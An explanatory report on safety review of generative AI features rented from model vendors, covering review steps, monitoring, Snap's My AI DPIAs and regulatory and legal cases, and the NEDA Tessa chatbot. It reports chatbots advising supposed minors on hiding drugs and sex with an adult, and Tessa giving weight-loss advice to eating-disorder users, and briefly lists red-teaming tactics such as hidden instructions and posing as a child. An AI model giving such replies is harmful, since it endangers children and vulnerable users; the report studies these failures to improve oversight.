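# How consumer companies review the safety of generative AI features built on other firms' models

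## What there is to review when a company adds a rented model to its product

A generative AI feature is a part of a consumer product that uses a generative model to produce text, speech or images. A generative model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to continue or answer whatever it receives. Few consumer companies build these models themselves. Most rent access from a model vendor such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and put the model into their own product under their own name, which makes them deploying companies. An early case was My AI, a chatbot that the messaging app Snapchat released in February 2023 using OpenAI's technology. Retailers, airlines, restaurant chains, device makers and toy makers followed.

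Safety review is the work of finding, judging and reducing the ways a feature could harm people, before and after release. This work is hard to divide when the model is rented, because the vendor knows the model but little about the customers, while the deploying company knows its customers but cannot look inside the model. An invented supermarket shopping assistant can show how the work is divided. Real ones are now common. *Grocers race to release AI assistants* (EMARKETER, 2026) describes assistants that turn a photo of a handwritten list into a full cart in seconds, and *Walmart launches AI shopping assistant in Canada, but are shoppers buying in?* (Marano, 2026) covered another launch in October.

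### One message through a shopping assistant

A shopper mentions in the chat that her daughter is allergic to nuts. A dozen messages later, she asks what she can bake for Saturday's party for under $15.

Only the shopper controls what she types into the chat. She may misspell words, write in Tagalog, attach a photo, or try to make the assistant swear. Another customer may write that he wants to hurt himself. The supermarket decides who may open the chat and what kinds of file it accepts, but otherwise has little control over what customers send.

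The supermarket's software builds a request around her question before sending it to the vendor. The request starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company sends to the model with every user message. Here, they tell the model to recommend only products in stock, give no medical advice and stay polite. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of system prompts, calls them the main way developers turn a general-purpose model into a specific product, and notes that users cannot see them. A careless line in the prompt therefore affects every conversation, and customers cannot identify it.

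The software also adds the earlier messages. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless", meaning that the model retains nothing between requests unless the developer arranges to include the history. If the supermarket's engineers send only the last ten messages to save money, the request no longer mentions the allergy, and the vendor can't restore that information.

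The company may also send the vendor account data, such as past orders, a home address or a loyalty card number, which improves the advice but increases the privacy risk. When the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths announced that it would rebuild its chatbot, Olive, on Google's Gemini model, RNZ's *How AI might help you do your supermarket shopping* (2026) reported that the new version would use insights Olive had collected over seven years. A reviewer has to establish which fields leave the company and how long the vendor keeps them. UK and EU law requires a written data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any high-risk use of personal data.

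The last item to review is the price and ingredient data from the supermarket's product database. A model has no access to today's prices unless someone connects it to a live source. Olive quoted wrong prices for basic items in early 2026, and the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) gives a weak connection to such a source as the likely reason.

The finished request goes to the vendor's model, which only the vendor controls. The supermarket gets text back, with no explanation of how the model produced it. The reply may be fluent but wrong. For example, it may suggest a sponge cake with almond flour or a brand of icing that does not exist.

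There is usually a guardrail between the model and the screen, meaning any instruction, filter or rule that someone adds around a model to prevent unwanted output. The system prompt contains guardrails too. Filters can inspect both the request before it reaches the model and the reply before the customer sees it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of one such filter, reports additional false refusals and extra computation. In a supermarket, a filter against violence might wrongly block a question about carving knives. Woolworths built eight automatic "judges" for the new Olive. According to iTnews' *Woolworths gives agentic-powered Olive chatbot to its 200,000 staff*, one recalculates every price and serving size, another checks product descriptions against legal and food safety requirements, and a third checks whether the assistant met the customer's goal, so a $25 basket fails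 if she asked for $20. Checks like these would catch a cake that costs too much, but they could miss the almond flour if the request no longer includes the allergy, because a correctly described almond cake is a good product for most people.

The supermarket then displays the reply and controls everything around it, including the warning above the chat, the button for reporting a bad answer, and whether the ingredients go straight into the cart. Older software can also affect what customers see. Olive also told customers about its "mother", and comments from Woolworths suggest that the model didn't produce those lines. They came from scripts several years old, which the system triggered when a customer typed something resembling a birth date.

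No test of Google's model would have found those scripts, which is a good argument for testing the whole product. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Measuring What Matters*, based on their work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They cite studies in which connecting a model to a document store, or making small changes to its system prompt, made its answers less safe. They add that a general safety filter does not account for a particular company's rules. Such a filter would pass a kind and sensible reply about self-harm, but a company may have decided that its refund chatbot should not discuss the subject.

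### Why a review of ordinary software falls short

A reviewer of an ordinary checkout page can rely on the same input giving the same result, the page accepting a limited set of inputs, and the code staying the same until the company changes it. With a rented model, the same input may give different results, the inputs are no longer limited, and whether the feature stays the same depends partly on the firm that supplies the model.

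A rented model can answer the same prompt differently each time, because it writes its reply a fragment at a time and picks each fragment partly at random from the likely candidates. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but some variation remains even at zero, because the result depends slightly on which other requests the vendor's computers are handling. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% with the smaller llama3.1-8b. Slight changes to the prompt raised those figures to 57% and 27%.

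Much of this variation is probably harmless rewording, since the gpt-4o-mini answers still shared most of their vocabulary. What matters to a reviewer is the rare answer that crosses a line. Say, to invent a number, that the assistant suggests something with nuts in one of every 200 replies to the party question. A tester who asks ten times has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If shoppers ask 100,000 times a year, about 500 of them get the bad answer. (How many tests are enough is a harder matter, and depends on the harm as well as the odds.)

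The inputs are a separate difficulty because, according to Goh and colleagues, the space of possible prompts is almost infinite and nobody can give a theoretical guarantee of safety. They offer development teams a "rough empirical assessment" of how well the product withstands simple or common attacks by a reasonably knowledgeable user. They wrote 1,600 basic test prompts for two public chatbots and used attack templates to expand them into 33,600 harder ones. They warn that even a perfect score on such a set does not mean zero risk.

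The vendor can also change the model, and does so openly in some cases. A developer who picks an automatically updated model name gets the latest stable model, as Google Cloud explains for Gemini. A developer who picks a fixed version can use it only until the vendor retires it. OpenAI gave notice in June 2026 that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December, and it advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the outputs before switching. Once Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists a model as retired, requests to that model fail. A supermarket that reviewed its assistant on GPT-5 therefore has to replace the model by mid-December, and its old test results won't cover the replacement. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) observes that such changes can alter a product's behaviour even when the company's own code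 stays the same.

Unannounced changes are harder to establish, and some of the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, "without any version change". But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2023 study compared explicitly different versions. Chishti and colleagues also report a piece of code from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change, but with three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness could explain the result just as well.

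Chauvin and colleagues made much better measurements. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the first fragment of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities means that something behind the address has changed, though the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and many firms host. They found none at the 19 endpoints on OpenAI's own service and two across four endpoints on Microsoft's Azure cloud. These results offer some reassurance to a company that rents a fixed version directly from OpenAI, but a company that rents an open model from a cheap host should probably assume that it will change. When the team asked some of the providers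 about the shifts, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

The supermarket would notice a change like this late, if at all. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update, it sometimes doesn't. No error message appears, because technically nothing has failed, and weeks pass before anyone connects the falling satisfaction scores with the update.

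### The steps of a safety review

Companies organize and name the stages differently, but the review usually follows six steps. The first is to describe who will use the feature, for what, with which data, and what it can do without asking permission. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask what authority the model has and which of its actions are irreversible. An assistant that only suggests a cake needs less review than one that also buys the ingredients.

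The reviewers then assess the risks, listing what could go wrong, how likely and how bad each item is, and what the company will do about it. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, drew up its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) with the help of tests by more than 30 companies. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* give the kit's four common risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and prompts written to break the system. Reviewers need to adapt a general list like this to the product. Goh and colleagues contrast a maker of aircraft parts, for which a wrong technical answer is the serious danger, with a companion chatbot, whose owner may tolerate an occasional made-up answer but no hateful remarks. The supermarket would put allergens near the top of its list. Somebody then has to accept or refuse the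 residual risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for the company's protective measures.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. Here testers would mention an allergy early and ask for recipes late, claim to be a doctor, paste in hidden instructions, or pretend to be twelve years old. After developers change something to fix a failure, the testers have to try again, because a new line in the system prompt can break something else. The *Lifecycle* survey is sceptical of fixing failures with more instructions and considers narrower privileges and firm limits on what the model can reach more reliable. The supermarket, for example, could have ordinary code remove every product containing nuts before the list reaches the model.

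At the launch gate, a named person or body must approve the release before it can go ahead. That decision needs a standard, and Chishti and colleagues propose that the deploying company write down measurable rules for the model's behaviour, test each category of risk separately, and block any release or model update that misses a threshold. Testing categories separately matters because an average can hide a serious failure in one of them. The supermarket might accept a clumsy tone in 5% of test replies but allow no replies containing a declared allergen. Approval can also be partial. In a staged release, the company gives the feature to a small group first and widens access as it finds and fixes problems. Woolworths gave the new Olive to its staff before the public, although that was a large group of more than 200,000 people.

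Monitoring starts once customers begin using the feature. NIST, the US standards institute, made testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents two of the four main concerns of its 2024 work on generative AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a later report for the institute (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), explains that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the ways people use a product. It divides monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, the stability of the service, people's experience of it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. A supermarket would do the first five at most. It would read samples of conversations, count complaints, and rerun its red-team prompts every week to catch changes on the vendor's side.

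The sixth step is withdrawing the feature. The company needs a switch that turns it off, someone with permission to use the switch at any time, including at weekends, and a replacement, such as the old search box. It also needs to keep the model version, the full request and the retrieved product data for each conversation. Without these records, nobody could work out afterwards whether the model, the database or the ten-message limit caused the problem in the conversation about the cake.

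### Review capacity

Review capacity is the staff, time, expertise, access and authority that a company has for safety review, relative to the number of features awaiting review. Staff and time are easy to count. Expertise means knowing how models fail and how the product's customers behave, and for a product that children use, it may mean having a child psychologist. Access means being able to find out what the vendor tested, what it found, which version of the model is running and when it will change. The vendor decides whether to share much of this. Authority is the power to stop a launch. If reviewers can only advise, a company can still release unsafe features even when it has plenty of the other four.

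In an example with invented numbers, the supermarket group employs four reviewers, who each have 30 hours a week for reviews after meetings and other duties, or 120 hours in total. A proper review takes 40 hours, so the team finishes three a week, but product teams submit five. The backlog grows by two a week and reaches 26 after 13 weeks. A new submission then waits almost nine weeks before anyone opens the file.

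Management can hire more reviewers. Five reviews at 40 hours each need 200 hours, or seven reviewers, and Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of hiring people with AI skills among the barriers they found through workshops and reading. Management can also let fewer features through, which product teams will resist. Or it can cut each review to 24 hours, which prevents the backlog without adding to the budget. People outside the company would see no difference, because every feature would still be reviewed and every form signed. The missing 16 hours would most likely come out of red teaming, which has no natural end and is easy to shorten.

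The example understates the workload because it counts only new features. Suppose the group already has 40 features in use, and each needs a 20-hour re-test once a year because a vendor has retired the underlying model. Those re-tests would take 800 hours a year, or about 15 of the team's 120 hours each week.

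## Snapchat's My AI, 2023 to 2026: from idea to launch in about two months

Outsiders can seldom see how a consumer company reviewed a feature before releasing it. My AI is an exception because the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), obtained Snap's internal risk assessments and published a long decision about them. Snap is the American company behind Snapchat, an app best known for photos and messages that disappear after the recipient views them. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) covers how Snap assessed the risks to people's personal data, but not whether the chatbot's answers were safe. American states have sued over the answers, and their claims are still allegations.

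### Eight weeks from idea to release

Snap told the ICO that it first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023. It later explained that it had waited for ChatGPT 3.5, because it wanted the technology to be good enough to serve its users. The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Snap first considers a generative AI feature |
| 22–24 February | Snap holds a series of meetings on the risks |
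| 24 February | First data protection impact assessment (DPIA) |
| 27 February | Release to paying subscribers |
| 13 April | Second DPIA |
| 19 April | Release to all UK users |
| 19 May | Third DPIA; the ICO formally demands every version |
| 26 May | Fourth DPIA |
| 23 June | The ICO tells Snap that it is investigating |
| 6 October | The ICO issues a preliminary enforcement notice |
| 22 November | Fifth DPIA |
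| 21 May 2024 | The ICO's final decision |

Even if somebody had the idea on New Year's Day, Snap had only eight weeks to design the feature, connect it to OpenAI's model, write the instructions, test it and assess the risks. The risk meetings ran from Wednesday to Friday of the last week before launch. The first DPIA is dated that Friday, and subscribers got the chatbot the following Monday. If the meetings had revealed a serious problem, Snap would probably have had to postpone the launch to fix it.

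The subscribers belonged to Snapchat+, a paid version of the app whose members sometimes get new features early. Snap told the ICO that it does this to see how its most engaged users receive them. This was a staged release, but the first group was a poor choice for safety because it had a much larger share of children than Snapchat's users as a whole, and the chatbot was untried. Between 1 March and 18 April, about 35.5% of My AI's daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. The share among all of Snapchat's daily UK users was about 14.5%, according to figures that Snap supplied in May 2024. Woolworths, by contrast, tried the new Olive on its own employees.

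The subscriber stage lasted 51 days and revealed problems. On 14 March, *The Washington Post* published the results of testing My AI. According to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand*, the chatbot told a tester posing as a 15-year-old how to hide alcohol and drugs from a parent, and gave one posing as a 13-year-old advice about having sex with an adult. Snap completed its second DPIA a month after the article, but the ICO reached the provisional view that this version, like the first, contained no additional measures for children. Six days after completing the second DPIA, Snap opened the chatbot to every user in the UK.

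Snap may have changed the chatbot in those weeks without recording the changes in the DPIA. By July it had told the ICO that it sent OpenAI a signal showing whether a user was under 18. So the second DPIA is good evidence about Snap's written assessment but weaker evidence about the product.

The ICO had little chance to comment in advance. On 17 March, Snap asked for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the wider release. The ICO then asked informally for the DPIA. Snap answered that the DPIA was a "live document", still changing as the company learned from the launch, and that it "was not minded to share it at this stage". It offered instead to answer a list of general questions about generative AI. The ICO issued a formal demand on 19 May. Snap sent the fourth version a week later and redacted copies of the first three on 31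 May. It argued that the redacted parts were confidential links to internal resources, and supplied full copies on 5 June.

### What Snap sent to OpenAI, and what it filtered

My AI worked much like the supermarket assistant described earlier. When a user wrote to it, Snap sent OpenAI the message, some of the user's previous messages, a few facts about the user, and Snap's system prompt. The facts included an age range, based on the lower of the user's declared age and the age Snap's systems had inferred. They also included the user's city, if the user had allowed Snapchat to see the phone's location. In the first four DPIAs, Snap gave the example of My AI using the city to recommend restaurants to a user who asks for the best Mexican food in town.

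By November 2023 Snap was sending more data to OpenAI, including any name and personality the user had given the chatbot. It also sent "Memories", short summaries of earlier conversations that let My AI recall facts about a person. When a user sent a voice note or photo, that went to OpenAI too. Snap kept the conversations, apart from voice notes, until the user deleted them or closed the account. It kept technical data about each message for 180 days.

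Snap checked each reply from OpenAI against a list of terms before showing it to the user, and displayed an error message instead if it found one. Certain words in the user's message triggered a prepared response with vetted information and sources of help. Snap also scanned photos with moderation software and gave a generic answer to users who sent something unsuitable. Snap described these guardrails to the ICO in November 2023, so it is not clear how many existed in February.

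A list of terms can catch slurs and explicit language, but it is much less useful against the kind of answer the *Post* obtained, because advice on covering up the smell of alcohol may contain no forbidden words. Whether that advice is acceptable depends on who is asking and why, so Snap had to rely on its instructions and the age signal, and on the model following them.

My AI received so many messages that even a small failure rate could produce many harmful replies. Microsoft's advertising business estimated in 2023 that 150 million people had sent it nearly 10 billion messages, a figure the Utah Division of Consumer Protection cites in its complaint. Nobody has published the actual rate of harmful replies, but a hypothetical rate of one per 100,000 messages would have meant about 100,000 of them.

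Snap used an internal model to look for signs that a user might want to buy something. When the model found them, Snap sent Microsoft the user's message, OpenAI's reply, an identifier for the user and some technical data, and Microsoft returned an advertisement to place inside My AI's answer. Microsoft's terms prohibited it from using the data to build profiles. The agreement for this service was dated 12 May 2023, less than a month after the wider UK release. The companies receiving the conversations therefore changed soon after Snap had assessed the feature, which is a reason to keep a DPIA up to date.

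### What the law requires, and what the first four DPIAs lacked

The duty to complete a DPIA before any high-risk use of personal data comes from Article 35 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, which mentions new technologies in particular. The DPIA must contain:

- a systematic description of what the company will do with the data, and why
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate to the purpose
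- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures that the company will take against those risks

These requirements concern the care a company takes, so a company can meet them and still reach a doubtful conclusion. The High Court has held that a company has to "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". According to the ICO's decision, for example, Snap considered whether people would tell a chatbot more than they tell a search engine and concluded that they would probably be "more tentative". Many people would find that surprising, given that Snap had designed My AI to act as an "AI best friend". The ICO was satisfied that Snap had considered the question and took no position on whether its answer was right.

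In the preliminary notice of October 2023, the ICO found the first four DPIAs inadequate on all four requirements. On the description, it found that Snap had not properly explained how it used conversations for advertising, which data it used for this, or how long it kept each kind. The first four versions did not give the number of people using the feature, and in the fourth Snap referred readers to its data science team for the latest figures. Nor did they clearly describe the sensitive information that users might reveal, such as their ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Snap had evidence that users were revealing it, because it kept a daily log of problems with My AI's responses from April to June 2023. (The log also shows that Snap was monitoring the chatbot after release, and that the findings did not reach the DPIA.)

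On necessity, the ICO objected that Snap had not considered how a conversation with a chatbot differs from a search, and so how the data might differ. On risks, it found that Snap had not assessed the effects of advertising to 13- to 17-year-olds, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, or of using a technology that teenagers might not understand. The assessment, which the ICO called "cursory", was a short table in which Snap rated each risk with single words and gave no reasons.

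Snap wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for teenagers, but in the first two versions it listed no extra measures to protect them. It also wrote that its policies on limiting data virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking conversations, but it did not explain what those policies were.

The fifth DPIA was much more thorough. Snap described step by step what it, OpenAI and Microsoft did with each kind of message. It named seven risks, including harmful or misleading answers and teenagers becoming isolated because they relied too much on the chatbot for emotional support. For each risk, Snap estimated the likelihood and severity, listed the measures it had taken, and rated the remaining risk. For the first time, it also listed the measures it had considered and rejected, with reasons. Snap then worked through the 15 standards of the ICO's code for online services that children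 use.

The measures Snap now listed for teenagers included the age signal sent to OpenAI, a simpler notice advising them to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer, a way for parents to see whether their child was using My AI, and controls to discourage children from using it to do their homework. Snap rated the risk of teenagers seeing unsuitable content, including advertisements, as high before these and other measures and medium after them. It lowered its rating of the risk that teenagers would not understand what happened to their data from high to low. The ICO checked that Snap had reasoned about these ratings but did not test the chatbot to see whether they were right.

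The fifth DPIA came 47 days after the preliminary notice, though Snap's staff and lawyers may have worked on it for longer, because Snap had known about the investigation since June. The revised assessment alone may have taken nearly as long as the whole project had taken from idea to release. It came almost nine months after the first subscribers began using the chatbot, too late to inform the decision to launch a product that millions of people already had.

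The ICO decided that Snap's DPIA complied with Article 35 as of 22 November 2023, and that it therefore had no grounds for an enforcement notice. Its criticisms of the first four versions remained provisional, and it made no finding about whether Snap's use of the data was lawful in other respects. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the announcement that closed the case, ICO executive director Stephen Almond called the investigation "a warning shot for industry". As a result of the investigation, Snap improved its DPIA, added a notice to the app and introduced some new protections for teenagers. It received no fine and did not have to interrupt the service.

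### The "high" risk that Snap accepted four times

In each of its first four DPIAs, Snap rated the harm to 13- to 17-year-olds as "probable" and "significant", with an overall risk of "high". After listing its protective measures, it rated the residual risk as "high" again and marked it "accepted". Under Article 36 of the UK GDPR, a company whose DPIA indicates a high risk even after protective measures must consult the ICO before it starts using the data. Consulting the ICO could have changed the timetable, but Snap did not do so before the launch.

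Snap said the entry was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said Snap had decided at the meetings of 22 to 24 February that its measures had dealt with all the high risks, and that the remaining risk to children was medium. Someone recorded this incorrectly in the first DPIA, and the error passed into the later versions "without anyone in the team noticing".

The ICO accepted that Snap's real conclusion had been "medium", so it found no breach of Article 36. However, it noted some inconsistency in the details Snap had given about its process and the error. It also observed that an error of this importance had appeared four times, even though Snap had described the process as "careful, thorough and rigorous".

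The explanation is plausible. People often prepare a new version of a form by copying the old one, and a company that wanted to conceal a high risk would be unlikely to write it down four times. But if the explanation is true, nobody at Snap noticed, over three months and four versions, that the company had officially accepted a high risk to children. Snap had reason to reread the short table during those months, because the *Post* had published its tests, the company had released the chatbot to everyone, and the ICO had started asking questions.

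Each rating was a single word with no written reasons, which probably made the error harder to notice. If Snap had written two sentences beside each rating to explain what risk remained and why it was tolerable, a reader would have seen that "high" did not match the explanation. Snap said that its detailed assessments were in other internal documents, which it called "Quips". That may well be true, but someone who read only the DPIA could not learn why Snap thought My AI was safe enough for teenagers.

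The DPIAs also fell behind the product. In the first three, Snap counted an in-app notice as a protective measure because it included an instruction not to share confidential or sensitive information. In May 2023 Snap moved that instruction to a support page, where far fewer people were likely to see it. Snap mentioned the new location in the fourth DPIA but gave no reason for the change, even though it had evidence that users were sharing sensitive information. The revised notice reached iPhones on 18 December and Android phones four days later. Snap had therefore weakened one of its listed protections for about seven months without assessing the effect.

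All of these problems would have been easy to prevent. Someone assigned to compare the DPIA with the product before each release could have corrected a rating or explained the removal of a warning in minutes. The problems resulted more from a lack of attention at the right moment than from a shortage of specialists.

### The American cases

On 16 January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) described the complaint as concerning risks and harms to young users. The investigation grew out of a routine check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement. The FTC said it had found "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or was about to. It does not usually announce referrals,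 but considered this announcement to be in the public interest.

Commissioner Ferguson (2025) objected strongly in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*. He argued that the complaint misread Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He had not taken part in the closed meeting that approved the referral, and called the meeting "farcical". Because the complaint was not public, he postponed a detailed analysis until the Department of Justice filed it.

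Neither statement is strong evidence about Snap's review. In a referral, the FTC asks government lawyers to consider a case, and no court had heard the evidence. The FTC did not describe any harmful reply or any part of Snap's testing, and Ferguson did not dispute any particular fact. They disagreed mainly about whether consumer law can apply to what a chatbot says.

Utah's lawsuit against Snap, filed in state court on 30 June 2025 under two consumer protection and privacy laws, contains far more detail. Most of the case concerns parts of Snapchat other than My AI, such as disappearing messages and features that allegedly encourage compulsive use. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection also alleges that Snap tested My AI for an unusually short time and released it without enough guardrails, while assuring the public that it was safe.

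Utah first published the complaint with much of the internal evidence blacked out, but later released most of the text. According to the state's summary in Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*, senior engineering managers at Snap called the rollout "reckless" because of insufficient testing. Employees also allegedly warned that My AI "hallucinates answers" and "can be tricked into saying just about anything".

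If these quotations are accurate and fair, they matter a great deal, because they come from people who knew how much testing Snap had done. But they are fragments selected by the opposing side in a lawsuit. The summary does not give their dates, so a manager may have written "reckless" before the launch, when Snap could still have postponed it, or after the bad publicity in March. It is also unclear how many people shared the view. The warning about tricking the chatbot is weaker evidence on its own, because people could trick every chatbot in 2023.

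Utah's investigators ran their own tests with accounts for supposed minors and report that My AI gave a supposed 15-year-old advice on flirting with a teacher. It also kept chatting with a user who claimed to be 12 and then 8, below Snapchat's minimum age of 13, and asked the supposed eight-year-old what she liked to do for fun. It told one test account, "I'm safe to use". The investigators also found that a user could restart the app to reach My AI without accepting the warning notice. The conversations are single examples, and Utah does not say how many attempts led to them, so they don't show how often the chatbot failed. They do suggest that the age signal in the fifth DPIA was not a dependable protection. Utah alleges that My AI was still giving minors unsuitable guidance when the state sued, a year and a half after Snap submitted that DPIA.

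The state also cites OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 was "not fully reliable" and should be used with care. The report it quotes is dated 27 March 2023, a month after subscribers received My AI and three weeks before the wider UK release. It is therefore evidence of what OpenAI was telling its customers before the wider release, but not of what Snap knew when it first launched My AI.

The dispute is also about whether users knew where their data went. Snapchat's Ghost Mode setting hides a user's location from friends, but My AI could still receive it, as Snap explained on a support page. Utah considers this disclosure inadequate because a teenager who turns on Ghost Mode will assume that the tracking has stopped. Utah makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's role, which Snap disclosed on a support page but, according to Utah, left out of its privacy policy.

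Some details in Utah's complaint may be unreliable. Utah says Snap introduced My AI in May 2023, but the ICO gives dates of 27 February and 19 April, which it took from correspondence with Snap. Utah also describes tests the *Post* ran in March, before Utah's own date for the introduction.

Snap rejects the accusation that it neglects safety. It told the Utah radio station KPCW (2025) that it "has no higher priority than the safety of Snapchatters" and had built safety features into the service from the start. It sued Utah's officials in federal court on 19 June, eleven days before the state filed its case. Snap's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) states that the company has doubled its trust and safety team since 2020, has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on moderation, safety and law enforcement teams, and lets parents block the chatbot from responding to their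 children.

Snap argued that Utah's threatened lawsuit would violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for material that other people post. Section 230 seems a better defence for Snapchat's messages than for My AI, because a message from a drug dealer comes from a third party, while My AI's replies come from a feature that Snap built and instructed. Courts may disagree, but Snap can't assume that the law covers both.

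The US District Court for the District of Utah refused to temporarily restrain the state (*Memorandum Decision and Order Denying Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*), and in March 2026 Judge Jill Parrish dismissed Snap's federal suit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026), she declined to get involved because doing so might interfere with the state's own case. She did not decide whether Utah's allegations were true. The state's case can now continue in state court, and the last event in the Utah Attorney General's *Social media litigation* timeline is still the filing of the suit against Snap.

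West Virginia then sued Snap on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that the state accuses Snap of releasing the chatbot to minors after only brief testing. The state points to the subscriber stage, which allegedly included thousands of teenagers and which Snap described as a way to "test new features at scale". It relies partly on the same newspaper tests as Utah, so the two lawsuits are not independent evidence of how the chatbot replied in those tests.

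West Virginia also alleges that, at one point, Snap did not review 96.7% of the accounts that users reported, and that Snap's own records describe a general safety team under strain. Snap would presumably point to the team's growth since 2020. Both claims could be true, because the number of reports can grow faster than the team. If the allegation is right, Snap added a chatbot with millions of users when it already could not keep up with user reports.

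### Who could have stopped the launch

Snap gave the ICO a list of the senior executives and teams who had considered the commercial case for My AI and decided to introduce it. All of them worked for the American parent company. Snap's British subsidiary provided local legal, policy and communications support, but Snap said the subsidiary had no role in deciding which features to offer or how to use people's data.

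The engineering managers in Utah's complaint may have been in a similar position. If they objected before the launch, Snap had people with the expertise to recognise the problem but either overruled them or did not give them the authority to stop the release. If they objected afterwards, the failure was instead that the review before launch did not draw out what Snap's engineers thought. Dated messages could show when they objected, and a trial may produce them.

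Article 36 did not give the ICO much power before the launch either. The duty to consult depends on the company's own rating of the residual risk, so a company that rates it "medium" can release the feature without consulting the ICO. This is reasonable for most products, because a regulator could not examine every new feature. But it lets the people who want to launch decide whether to seek outside scrutiny, and Snap made that decision in the last three working days before the release.

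In October 2023, the ICO went much further and issued a preliminary notice proposing to make Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had confirmed in writing that a revised DPIA was adequate. In practice, this would have shut off the chatbot in the UK. The notice came more than seven months after the first release, and Snap produced the fifth DPIA before the ICO had to act on its proposal.

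Users also had limited control over My AI. Snap placed it at the top of the chat list, above people's friends, and in November 2023 only paying subscribers could remove it from there. People could ignore it, and Snap collected no My AI data from those who never wrote to it. In February 2024, almost a year after teenagers began using the chatbot, Snap told the ICO that parents could now turn it off.

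## Customer chatbots that failed in public, and who had to pay, 2023 to 2026

The ICO closed its case against Snap without a fine, and the American lawsuits over My AI are undecided. Ordinary customer-service chatbots have done less harm, but their failures are often easier to trace to a cause. Some failed after somebody changed them, and others failed when customers tried to break them. In two cases, a tribunal or court ordered the company to pay after its chatbot gave wrong answers to sensible questions.

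### Changes after release

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. NEDA is a charity, not a consumer company, but its case is the clearest example of a supplier changing a product that experts had already tested. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University, helped lead the team that built Tessa with NEDA's money. The team gave Tessa only prewritten replies because they thought AI was not ready for these users, and they tested that version. Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, ran it for NEDA for free. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass made a "systems upgrade" in 2022 that included a question-and-answer feature based on a generative model.

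In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa, the chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), how it supported people with eating disorders. Its replies included advice to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. A general safety filter would probably allow this advice, which is common in diet programmes but can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots of the conversation.

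NEDA and Cass disagree about who knew of the change. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, says NEDA's contract covered it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says Cass never told NEDA, which would have refused. In a statement to Cheddar News, NEDA said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Nobody can settle this without reading the contract. On either account, there is no sign that eating disorder specialists tested the generative version before the public used it.

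There had also been warnings. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders organisation, complained that Tessa had told her to snack on fruit instead of "unhealthy" chips. NEDA passed on her screenshots and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says those lines were prewritten, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote them. Rauws adds that in early 2023 NEDA reported another bad reply, which came from the generative feature. Thompson does not know which reply he means. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA had seen the new feature go wrong months before Maxwell did. Even if he is wrong, the October complaint was a good reason to retest the whole bot, because nobody could agree on where its words had come from.

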